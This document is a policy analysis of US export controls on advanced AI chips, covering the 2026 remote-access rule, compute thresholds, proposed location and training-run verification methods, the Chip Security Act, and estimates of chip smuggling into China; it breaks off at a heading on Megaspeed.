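Chinese companies could also get around the American export controls by renting chips in other countries. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client note, traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS took the same position in 2014. An export meant moving a chip, software or technical knowledge across a border. A customer in Shanghai who ran a job on a machine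 in Malaysia moved none of these, so American rules could keep the chip out of Shanghai but did not stop the customer from using it remotely.

The November 2026 rule closes much of that gap by requiring a licence for the chip, without declaring that renting is an export. Under a new section of BIS's regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 TPP in total.

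BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and the details could still change.

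Several parts of the rule decide how far it reaches.

As with sales of chips, a customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever it operates. The same test applies to Macau and more than twenty embargoed countries. A start-up with Chinese founders that has really moved its head office to Singapore would not count as Chinese under this test. But the rule also directs data centres, chip plants and exporters to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control", according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

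The requirement applies if the person moving the chip knows of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as under the FDPR. A seller who believes, after a proper check, that a data centre will serve only Brazilian banks is not at fault if the data centre later takes on a large Chinese client.

**Changes of use.** The data-centre operator may be at fault in that case. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also covers a later change from a permitted use to a prohibited one, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. An operator can therefore need an American licence for a new use of its chips, even if they stay in the same building.

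The 12,000,000 TPP limit applies to the total in one data centre or across several linked ones. Data centres are linked if the operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Without this provision, an operator could split a Chinese client's chips between two buildings and stay under the limit in each.

The de minimis rule does not exempt a covered American chip from the control when it is built into a foreign-made server, even if most of the server's parts are foreign.

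In a hypothetical case, a German operator buys 5,000 H100s for German customers and puts them in two data centres, in Frankfurt and Norway. It needs no licence. A year later, a company from Shenzhen rents 500 of the chips in Frankfurt, with a combined TPP of 7.9 million, and 300 in Norway, with 4.7 million. Each site is below the threshold if the operator runs them separately, but if it runs them as one system, the total is 12.7 million and it needs a licence.

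The case is less clear if ten Chinese companies rent 80 chips each. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to compute provided to the plural "companies", which suggests adding all the Chinese clients together, while Wiley refers to "an entity". Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and on how compute is added up.

Operators that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

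The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand depends on where the chips are going and applies whether or not there is a Chinese customer. Johnson reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere.

The new section also does not appear to cover chips in the United States. In American export law, an in-country transfer takes place inside a foreign country, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia uses hardware that nobody has exported, reexported or transferred. BIS says its concern is with data centres in third countries.

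### How much training fits under the threshold?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

At 40% utilisation, each H100 performs about 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days:

758 × 3.08 × 10^21 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Reaching the threshold takes less equipment with newer hardware. Nvidia sells its GB200 chips in racks of 72, and each rack has a TPP of about 2.9 million. Four racks fall just short of the threshold, and five go well over it.

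The same calculation makes it possible to compare the threshold with the quantities in the AI Diffusion Rule:

| Quantity | TPP | H100 equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access threshold, 2026 | 12 million | 758 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Yearly licence-free amount for one company, 2025 rule | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Three-year allocation for one country, 2025 rule | 790 million | 49,900 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
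| Largest allowance for a validated operator from outside the allied group, per country, 2025 rule | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9.8 × 10^26 |

BIS said the country allocation would let countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier", but a country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have completed a 10^26 FLOP run in about 59 days. BIS may have expected the frontier to move well past 10^26 by 2027, or expected that buyers within a country would not pool their chips. Either way, the allocation limited how many chips a country had, but the chips' owners could decide how large any single run would be.

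The 2026 threshold is much tighter. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 43 times what 758 H100s can do in 90 days, so it would take them more than ten years, longer than any developer would wait. If the threshold holds, a Chinese company can't carry out a run of that size in a third-country data centre without somebody applying for a licence.

The same 758 chips would, however, finish a run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold that Anthropic now recommends, in about 386 days. In 8-bit arithmetic, it could take about half as long. A run this long is possible because TPP measures speed, and section 744.24 doesn't limit how long a customer may rent the chips.

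A customer might also rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unrelated operators. That would be enough for several smaller runs, but using all the chips for one large run would require connecting the sites over long distances, which is slow and technically difficult. It is unclear whether sites count as "linked" when the only connection between them is the customer's own software.

### Whose run is it?

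BIS meant the restrictions to hinder companies from "countries of concern" that use American chips "to train advanced SI models", according to the text that Johnson quotes. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) But the test for whether a licence is needed depends on who the customer is and how much compute they rent, and does not mention training.

Limiting who may use the chips can have very different results from limiting training runs. A Chinese bank that uses 1,000 H100s in Thailand to answer customers' questions, and trains nothing, is over the threshold. A Chinese laboratory that spends fourteen months training a 10^25 FLOP model on 700 H100s in Germany is under it. The rule doesn't apply to a French company that uses a hundred times as much compute to train a model in France for its own use, or to an American company that does the same in Texas.

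The rule does distinguish between uses of the chips in one respect. Morrison Foerster mention an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. So BIS is willing to treat some kinds of work differently, but it has done so to allow a harmless use and has not singled out large training runs as dangerous.

The January and November policies also fit together badly if their purpose is to limit training. Under the January policy, a company in Shenzhen could apply to buy tens of thousands of H200s and install them in China, where American officials could not walk in and inspect them. Under the November rule, the same company cannot rent 800 H100s in Germany unless the operator gets a licence. The combination makes some sense as trade and security policy, because BIS can count and cap the chips it licenses for China, whereas it previously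 had no oversight of rented chips.

BIS could write a rule that applies to training runs themselves. Other sections of its regulations have long restricted goods according to the activity they will support, such as making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A new section could require a licence from anyone who knows that a chip will be used in a training run above, say, 10^25 FLOP, whatever the customer's nationality. The training clause in the AI Diffusion Rule came fairly close to this, although it exempted allied countries. Under the new section, sellers and operators would have to find out what their customers were training, which is much harder than finding out where they are headquartered.

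Even a rule like that would not reach most of the world's AI compute, which is in the United States, because BIS's powers under the Export Control Reform Act cover exports, reexports and transfers abroad. An American developer facing a limit on its data centre in Norway could move the training run to Texas. To stop it there, Congress would have to pass a domestic law that limits training directly.

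## What can be verified with the powers these rules give?

A government that licenses a sale can require the seller or buyer to produce evidence as a condition of the sale. BIS's January policy on China already does this by requiring sellers to list the intended remote users and send sample chips to a laboratory. BIS could require much more. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten kinds of check that could be running within about a year, grouped by whether they show where a chip is, who has it, or what that person does with it.

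BIS is too small to do most of this work itself. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. They would therefore assign many of the tasks to exporters and to independent auditors accredited by BIS, although no accreditation scheme exists yet.

| Shows | Check | Who could carry it out | Status | Rated effectiveness |
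|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Tracing export documents | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Needs adapting | Low |
| Where | On-site inspection | Auditor or BIS | In use | High |
| Where | Fixed video cameras | Auditor or BIS | Needs adapting | Medium |
| Where | Live video tour | Auditor or BIS | Needs adapting | Medium |
| Where | Random return of chips | BIS, with auditors' help | New | High |
| Where | Timing a chip's replies | Chip maker, with exporter or owner | New | High |
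| Who | Deeper customer checks | Exporter or auditor | In use | Medium |
| Who | Audits of those checks | Auditor and BIS | Needs adapting | Medium |
| What for | Comparing stated use with line of business | Auditor | Needs adapting | Low |
| What for | Adding up rented compute | Cloud provider, reporting to auditor or BIS | New | Medium |

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. "High" is supposed to mean that even a well-funded, state-backed organisation would find the check difficult to evade. That rating looks generous for at least two of the three checks that get it.

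### Where is the chip?

The most direct method is on-site inspection. Inspectors obtain the inventory and a map of the racks in advance, then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the inventory. But they need a reliable record of what should be in the building, and export filings only show how many chips a company has received over the years. BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, so BIS would have to add that requirement, as it did for validated data-centre operators.

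Inspectors can also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro set out non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels for inspectors to count. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the machines run.

Inspecting a site by video is cheaper than traveling to it, but an operator could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. An auditor can make this harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

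A random return request reverses the journey. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline is what makes it a test of location, because a chip in Shenzhen is hard to get to Kuala Lumpur in time. Suppose that an operator with 10,000 chips has secretly sold 500 of them. One request has a 5% chance of naming a missing chip, but sixty requests will almost certainly name at least one:

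1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Data centres already remove chips that fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs that found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, or 45 in a fleet of 10,000. They expect returns to add only a small fraction to this work. Sixty returns would more than double it, though it would still be a small job for an operator of that size. The larger obstacle is that BIS has no central register of who owns which chip, so it can't pick serial numbers at random.

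The proposal that has attracted the most attention relies on timing. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. But an advanced AI chip has a unique cryptographic key built into it, which it can use to sign a message. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a short message, called a ping, and the chip returns a signed reply. The server measures the delay. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay gives a maximum distance:

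maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore pings a chip that should be just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, and gets a reply after 2 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond through a vacuum, and about 200 through optical fibre, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in China. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and the round trip would take at least 13 milliseconds, or about 20 through fibre.

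If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away. It might be in Shenzhen, or in Johor behind a slow connection. A fast reply can therefore clear a chip, while a slow one only gives officials a reason to look further. Honest owners' chips can reply quickly only if somebody puts landmark servers close to the data centres.

Chip location verification is coarse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles. That is enough for export controls, which need to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China. It cannot reliably show whether 5,000 chips are in one building or split between two a few miles apart, which an inspector looking for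 a large training run would want to know.

A smuggler could defeat a location check in several ways. If officials set their cut-off by the speed of ordinary internet connections, which is well below the physical limit, a faster private fibre line could make a distant chip look near. The smuggler could also take over a landmark server. Someone who has the chip might extract its key and install it in a machine in Malaysia, which would then respond in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by measurable peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

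Pings also provide no information about a chip in a crate, because a chip can respond only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network. A chip that doesn't respond could be broken, in storage or in the wrong country, and someone can interpret the missing response only if they know which chips should respond. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, therefore recommends that a single body keep track of each chip's intended location even when the chip changes hands.

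CSET considers a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads, the most robust and feasible approach. It rates pings above mail-in inspections, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate both pings and random returns "high" for effectiveness. CSET also warns that the shortcomings of location checks "have received insufficient attention to date". It expects the checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, which seems a fairer description of what they would achieve against a state than "high" effectiveness.

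The cost of verifying chip locations this way is modest. Avellar and Grunewald put it at under $1 million to develop the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers, using figures from an earlier proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. $12.5 million would buy fewer than 400 H100s at their release price. According to the proposal, timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

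Nvidia already has a tool of this sort, called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes it as combining server data with communication delays. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that buy its chips and rent them out) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool now monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the 20 million AI chips that the big designers had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chip it covers or what will happen to an operator that refuses. Voltgrid News relays a report that only the two newest generations support the signed replies, which would leave out the H100.

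### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The March version gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that are exported or change hands abroad. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

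The Chip Security Act would leave the choice of verification mechanism to the Commerce Department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals as options. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts about four options and notes that any one would be enough. The department could therefore satisfy the law by requiring company attestations alone.

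Rehman admits to having no legal background, but the second criticism is hard to dispute. The bill calls the on-site audits "periodic" and does not require them to be random or unannounced, so an owner who knows when the auditors are coming has time to move things. Rehman also complains that the deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version, but they are upper limits, and the department could act sooner.

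The bill does not require chips to respond to a violation. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supporting the bill, the text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. That answers one of Nvidia's objections. But a diverted chip would keep working while officials decided what to do, as would a chip being used in a forbidden training run.

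The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it, so the only source for this account is Foster, who wants the bill passed. Still, Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds less than three weeks later, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The association's word "untested" is fair, though, when applied to how well tracking would withstand a serious attempt at cheating.

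The bill now depends on the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed adding a group of chip measures to the defence bill (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, citing *Politico*). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills, and that Scott's approval was the last they needed. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text. If the bill becomes law this month with the March deadline intact, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027.

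Foster intends to propose a stricter measure in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would come much closer to controlling training, since officials could withhold the licence.

### Who has it, and what for?

A chip can be where it is supposed to be and still be used by the wrong customer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location ping would look the same whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

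Exporters already collect a buyer's name, address, affiliations and accounts. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add the ultimate owners, the directors and the location of the data centre. The exporter would screen all of these against the government's lists, using commercial software that traces ownership through company filings. This screening can expose a shell company before it gets any chips if the filings are complete, but it cannot show what happens after delivery.

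An auditor could then confirm that the exporter made the checks. But exporters would decide which customers are large enough to report, so a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could leave a customer out. BIS could catch some omissions by comparing the reports with licences and shipping records.

When an operator rents out its chips, the customers who matter are the ones renting them, and Nvidia may be able to learn more about them than BIS can. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment on The Information's report. A neocloud that refuses can be left without chips while its competitors grow. Nvidia also has commercial reasons to want the lists, and it may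 not collect exactly what a regulator would.

The checks on use are the weakest of the three groups. An auditor can compare a customer's stated use with its registered line of business, and might notice a biology laboratory renting an implausible amount of compute. This comparison is almost useless for enforcing a limit on training, because a frontier developer's business is training models. Its declaration would match its company records whether it planned a run of 10^24 FLOP or 10^27 FLOP.

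Adding up the compute that each customer rents is far more promising. The cloud provider would calculate the total in FLOP from its allocation logs and bills, using the same formula as for a training run. Since the November rule, operators have had a reason to record at least the number and speed of the chips that Chinese customers rent.

Suppose that a company rents 2,000 H100s for 180 days. The bill shows 8.64 million chip-hours, and at peak speed that would be:

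8.64 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

At 30% utilisation, the real total is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just below a ceiling of 10^25. At 40%, it is 1.2 × 10^25, above the ceiling. The bill doesn't show which utilisation figure is right. If the provider cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using a default assumption or an estimate from power use, so whether a customer near the limit passes could depend on a guess.

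The total also covers all of the customer's computing, whether the company trained one large model, trained twenty small ones, or mostly answered users' questions. An audit of this kind can clear a customer whose total is below the ceiling, but it can't prove that a customer above it carried out a forbidden run.

Cloud providers' reports may also arrive too late. Under the proposal, they would report twice a year, but 32,500 H100s can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A customer could also spread its work over several providers, so the providers would have to share information. A developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider and would have to report on itself.

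### Checking the training run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines how to verify an international agreement rather than compliance with an export licence. The rules it considers cover the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers' declarations are true and that nobody is doing large-scale work without declaring it. Location and customer checks can help with the second task because they account for chips, but they help very little with the first.

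Regulators currently tend to have only the developer's declaration, as with the EU's threshold. Inspectors could test a declaration by repeating part of the training. The developer would keep the training code, the data and copies of the model saved throughout training. Inspectors would pick a random stretch of training between two saved copies, repeat it on a separate computer and check whether they got the same result.

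Inspectors would not need a very big computer to repeat part of a training run. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^24 FLOP, which 325 H100s can do in 90 days at 40% utilisation. But a cheating developer could prepare code and data specifically to pass a partial rerun, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open research problem. Developers would also be handing over some of their most valuable secrets. The proposed answer is a small cluster that both sides can physically guard, so that inspectors learn whether the results match but can't take the model away.

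Inspectors must also check whether the declared work accounts for everything the site did. Power meters could help, because chips draw more electricity when they work harder. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts, and a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP on 3,250 of those chips would use about 3% of that power. To detect it, inspectors would have to predict the power use of the declared work more precisely than that, and researchers have yet to work out how. A developer could also hide a run by understating how efficient its declared run was.

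Devices on the cables between chips would give inspectors a more direct view, since chips constantly exchange data during a large training run. Inspectors could add some of these devices to existing data centres, but the strongest would require new hardware around the chips. Security features inside the chip could record the most detail, but inspectors would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and owners might need to replace older chips.

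Baker and colleagues describe six separate layers of verification: built-in features, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that together the layers would compensate for one another's failures. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical layers will probably be possible to evade until much more research is done. The study draws on earlier work and 18 expert interviews, and does not report any trial of the complete system.

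BIS could try to write some of these checks into a licence, for example by requiring power meters and reruns. That would go further than the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let BIS officials review validated operators' records on site. A Malaysian operator short of chips might well accept such a condition. But it would apply only to chips that need a licence, so it would not cover data centres in the United States.

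### Small runs are hard to find

All of this assumes that inspectors know where the data centres are. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. Avellar and Grunewald cite this as a warning against relying on inspections alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten find satellites reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s. They also report that the sites researchers have located hold only 15% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, or about 3 million. For most of the rest, outsiders know who owns the chips but not which building they are in. The American government could probably close much of that gap easily by telling Google and Microsoft to list their data centres, which they are not hiding from it, but the remaining chips would be harder to locate.

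A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, just below the limit of what satellites can reliably find, could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is enough for three consecutive training runs of 10^25 FLOP, the ceiling that Anthropic now recommends. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same site about ten months. Completing a single 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days requires only about 3 megawatts, far below what satellites can reliably find.

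The reason for recommending a lower ceiling makes the problem worse. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders therefore misjudged the size of training runs at one of the world's most closely watched companies, even though nobody had forbidden those runs.

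Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given ability by three each year. A model that now takes 32,500 H100s for 90 days would take about 10,800 after one year and 3,600 after two. The number of chips would start well above the satellite limit, come close to it in a year and be far below it in two. Regulators could lower the ceiling to keep up, as Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend, but they would then have to find much smaller sites. If they left the ceiling unchanged, inspectors could still enforce it while the most capable models fell below it. Developers can also split a run across several sites, which weakens any threshold that applies to each site separately.

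This makes the register of chips more important than the satellites. A regime that had tracked every chip since it left the factory would notice that 3,250 were missing, without needing to spot a 3-megawatt building from space. Export controls are fairly well suited to building such a register for new chips, but they can do much less about the roughly one million existing chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

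### Who sees the evidence?

The results of the export checks all go to BIS. Nvidia collects the location data, its customers can show the data to BIS in an audit, and BIS interprets them. CSET recommends that a trusted third party operate the ping system to avoid conflicts of interest, but BIS would certify that party. This arrangement might satisfy an American senator who doubts Nvidia, but it would do little to reassure an official in Beijing who also doubts BIS.

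Chinese officials have already objected to such tools. In 2025 China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" in its H20 chip, a model made for the Chinese market, after claims that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). When congressional leaders moved to put the Chip Security Act into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

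China could learn nothing about training runs in the United States from even a perfect record of every exported chip. Washington could publish the data and extend the checks to American sites, but Chinese officials would still be relying on keys that an American company had put into the chips, with no independent way to tell a true report from a false one. American officials would have the same problem if Huawei offered to certify the data centre at Horinger.

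Baker and colleagues want monitoring devices that both sides have examined, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. An American export licence could require an operator in Malaysia to install such a device, but it could not give Chinese engineers the right to inspect one in Texas.

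## How much evasion has there been?

News reports often use "smuggling" for three different ways in which Chinese companies have obtained advanced AI computing. The first is diversion, a crime under American law, in which traders have moved Nvidia chips into China without the required licence. Second, Chinese companies have rented chips in foreign data centres, which American rules mostly allowed until November 2026. Third, Huawei has obtained processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside packaged chips, from TSMC through another company's orders. Each could account for hundreds of thousands of H100s' worth of computing, but the quality of the evidence varies a lot. Stricter checks on exported servers would stop only the diversion.

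### Estimates of diverted chips

CNAS (2023) estimated that smuggling was still small but predicted that it would increase, because a growing share of the world's chips would be fast enough to fall under the controls. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range from 1% to 40%.

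The most detailed newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled up to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses H100 equivalents rather than a count of chips because smugglers have moved on to faster chips, and one B200 does the work of more than two H100s.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first began with a dozen cases of diverted or missing chips from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

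They also estimated sales inside China, where reselling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. They multiplied a guess at the number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by a guess at how many chips each one sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. This gave about 700,000 chips. They then combined the two simulations to produce the final estimate.

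The table compares the estimates with the 32,500 H100s that a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need. One estimate, cited by Epoch AI, is by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. Epoch AI also converted the CNAS figure into H100 equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | H100 equivalents (range) | Share of China's compute (range) | 10^26 FLOP runs at once (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 10% of new training compute (1–40%) | 3 (0.4–18) |
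| Zakaria | To end of 2025 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 27% of total (14–52%) | 14 (6–40) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | About a third of total (19–57%) | 20 (9–49) |

The share ranges in the last two rows assume that China got about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, a total implied by Epoch AI's figures. The ranges exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

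The three estimates are closer to one another than their evidence justifies, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its model of Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. If CNAS badly misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

The last column is also only arithmetic. A large training run needs closely connected chips, but reporters in China mostly found small traders, many of whom sold dozens of chips a month. One trader said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Chips scattered among hundreds of buyers could not support twenty frontier training runs, though the biggest cases involve shipments large enough to build a serious cluster.

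Customs records can point to smuggling even when no one has been caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices and mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes for the largest criminal case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100 equivalents. Some of the gap may have innocent explanations, because customs services often disagree about goods that pass through a third port and not every server contains AI chips. Still, the gap makes it harder to believe that smuggling is only small-scale.

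### Why the detected cases cannot settle the rate

The calculation from known cases comes down to one division:

total smuggled = chips in detected cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose that 150,000 of the H100 equivalents in the known cases really arrived. The total then depends on how much smuggling investigators and journalists have found:

150,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000

150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000

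150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,500,000

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a median estimate of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Epoch AI argues that the detection rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. That is plausible, but the estimate is still a guess based on analogy.

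More cases would not necessarily make it easier to estimate how much evasion there has been. A rise in prosecutions could mean that smuggling has grown or that investigators have become better at finding it. The known cases are also not a random sample. Reporters find sellers who advertise, and prosecutors find schemes that leave a trail in the United States. Both would be much less likely to find a Chinese company that quietly arranged its own imports.

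Two cases on the list also make up almost 90% of the total. Epoch AI attributes about 141,000 H100 equivalents to the server case and 111,000 to Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company. Its model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Epoch AI's claim that the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000 is therefore odd, since its own 90% range starts slightly below that.

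A random check of exported chips would give a much better answer. If inspectors drew 1,000 serial numbers from all the chips sold in Southeast Asia and couldn't find 50 of those chips, they could estimate that about 5% were missing, whether or not anyone had reported a crime. BIS has no register to draw such a sample from.

### The $2.5 billion server case

The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro's servers. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants allegedly arranged for a large share of them to go to China.

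The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers the company bought, though headlines often present it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no figure for the rest. They also allege that most of the company's servers ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did. Scaling Epoch AI's estimate for the whole case down to $510 million gives about 29,000 H100 equivalents. If the allegation is true, China received almost enough chips in a few weeks to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days.

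Part of the case is now more than an allegation, because Sun pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export controls and to three other counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea does not establish the full amount, or anything about the other two men. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and the manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has been moved to March 2027. Super Micro itself is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

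Cases with firmer numbers tend to be much smaller. The plea deal in the Hao Global case supports the conclusion that 1,776 H100s reached China. Those chips would take about four and a half years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but less than six months to complete one of 10^25 FLOP.

### Megaspeed

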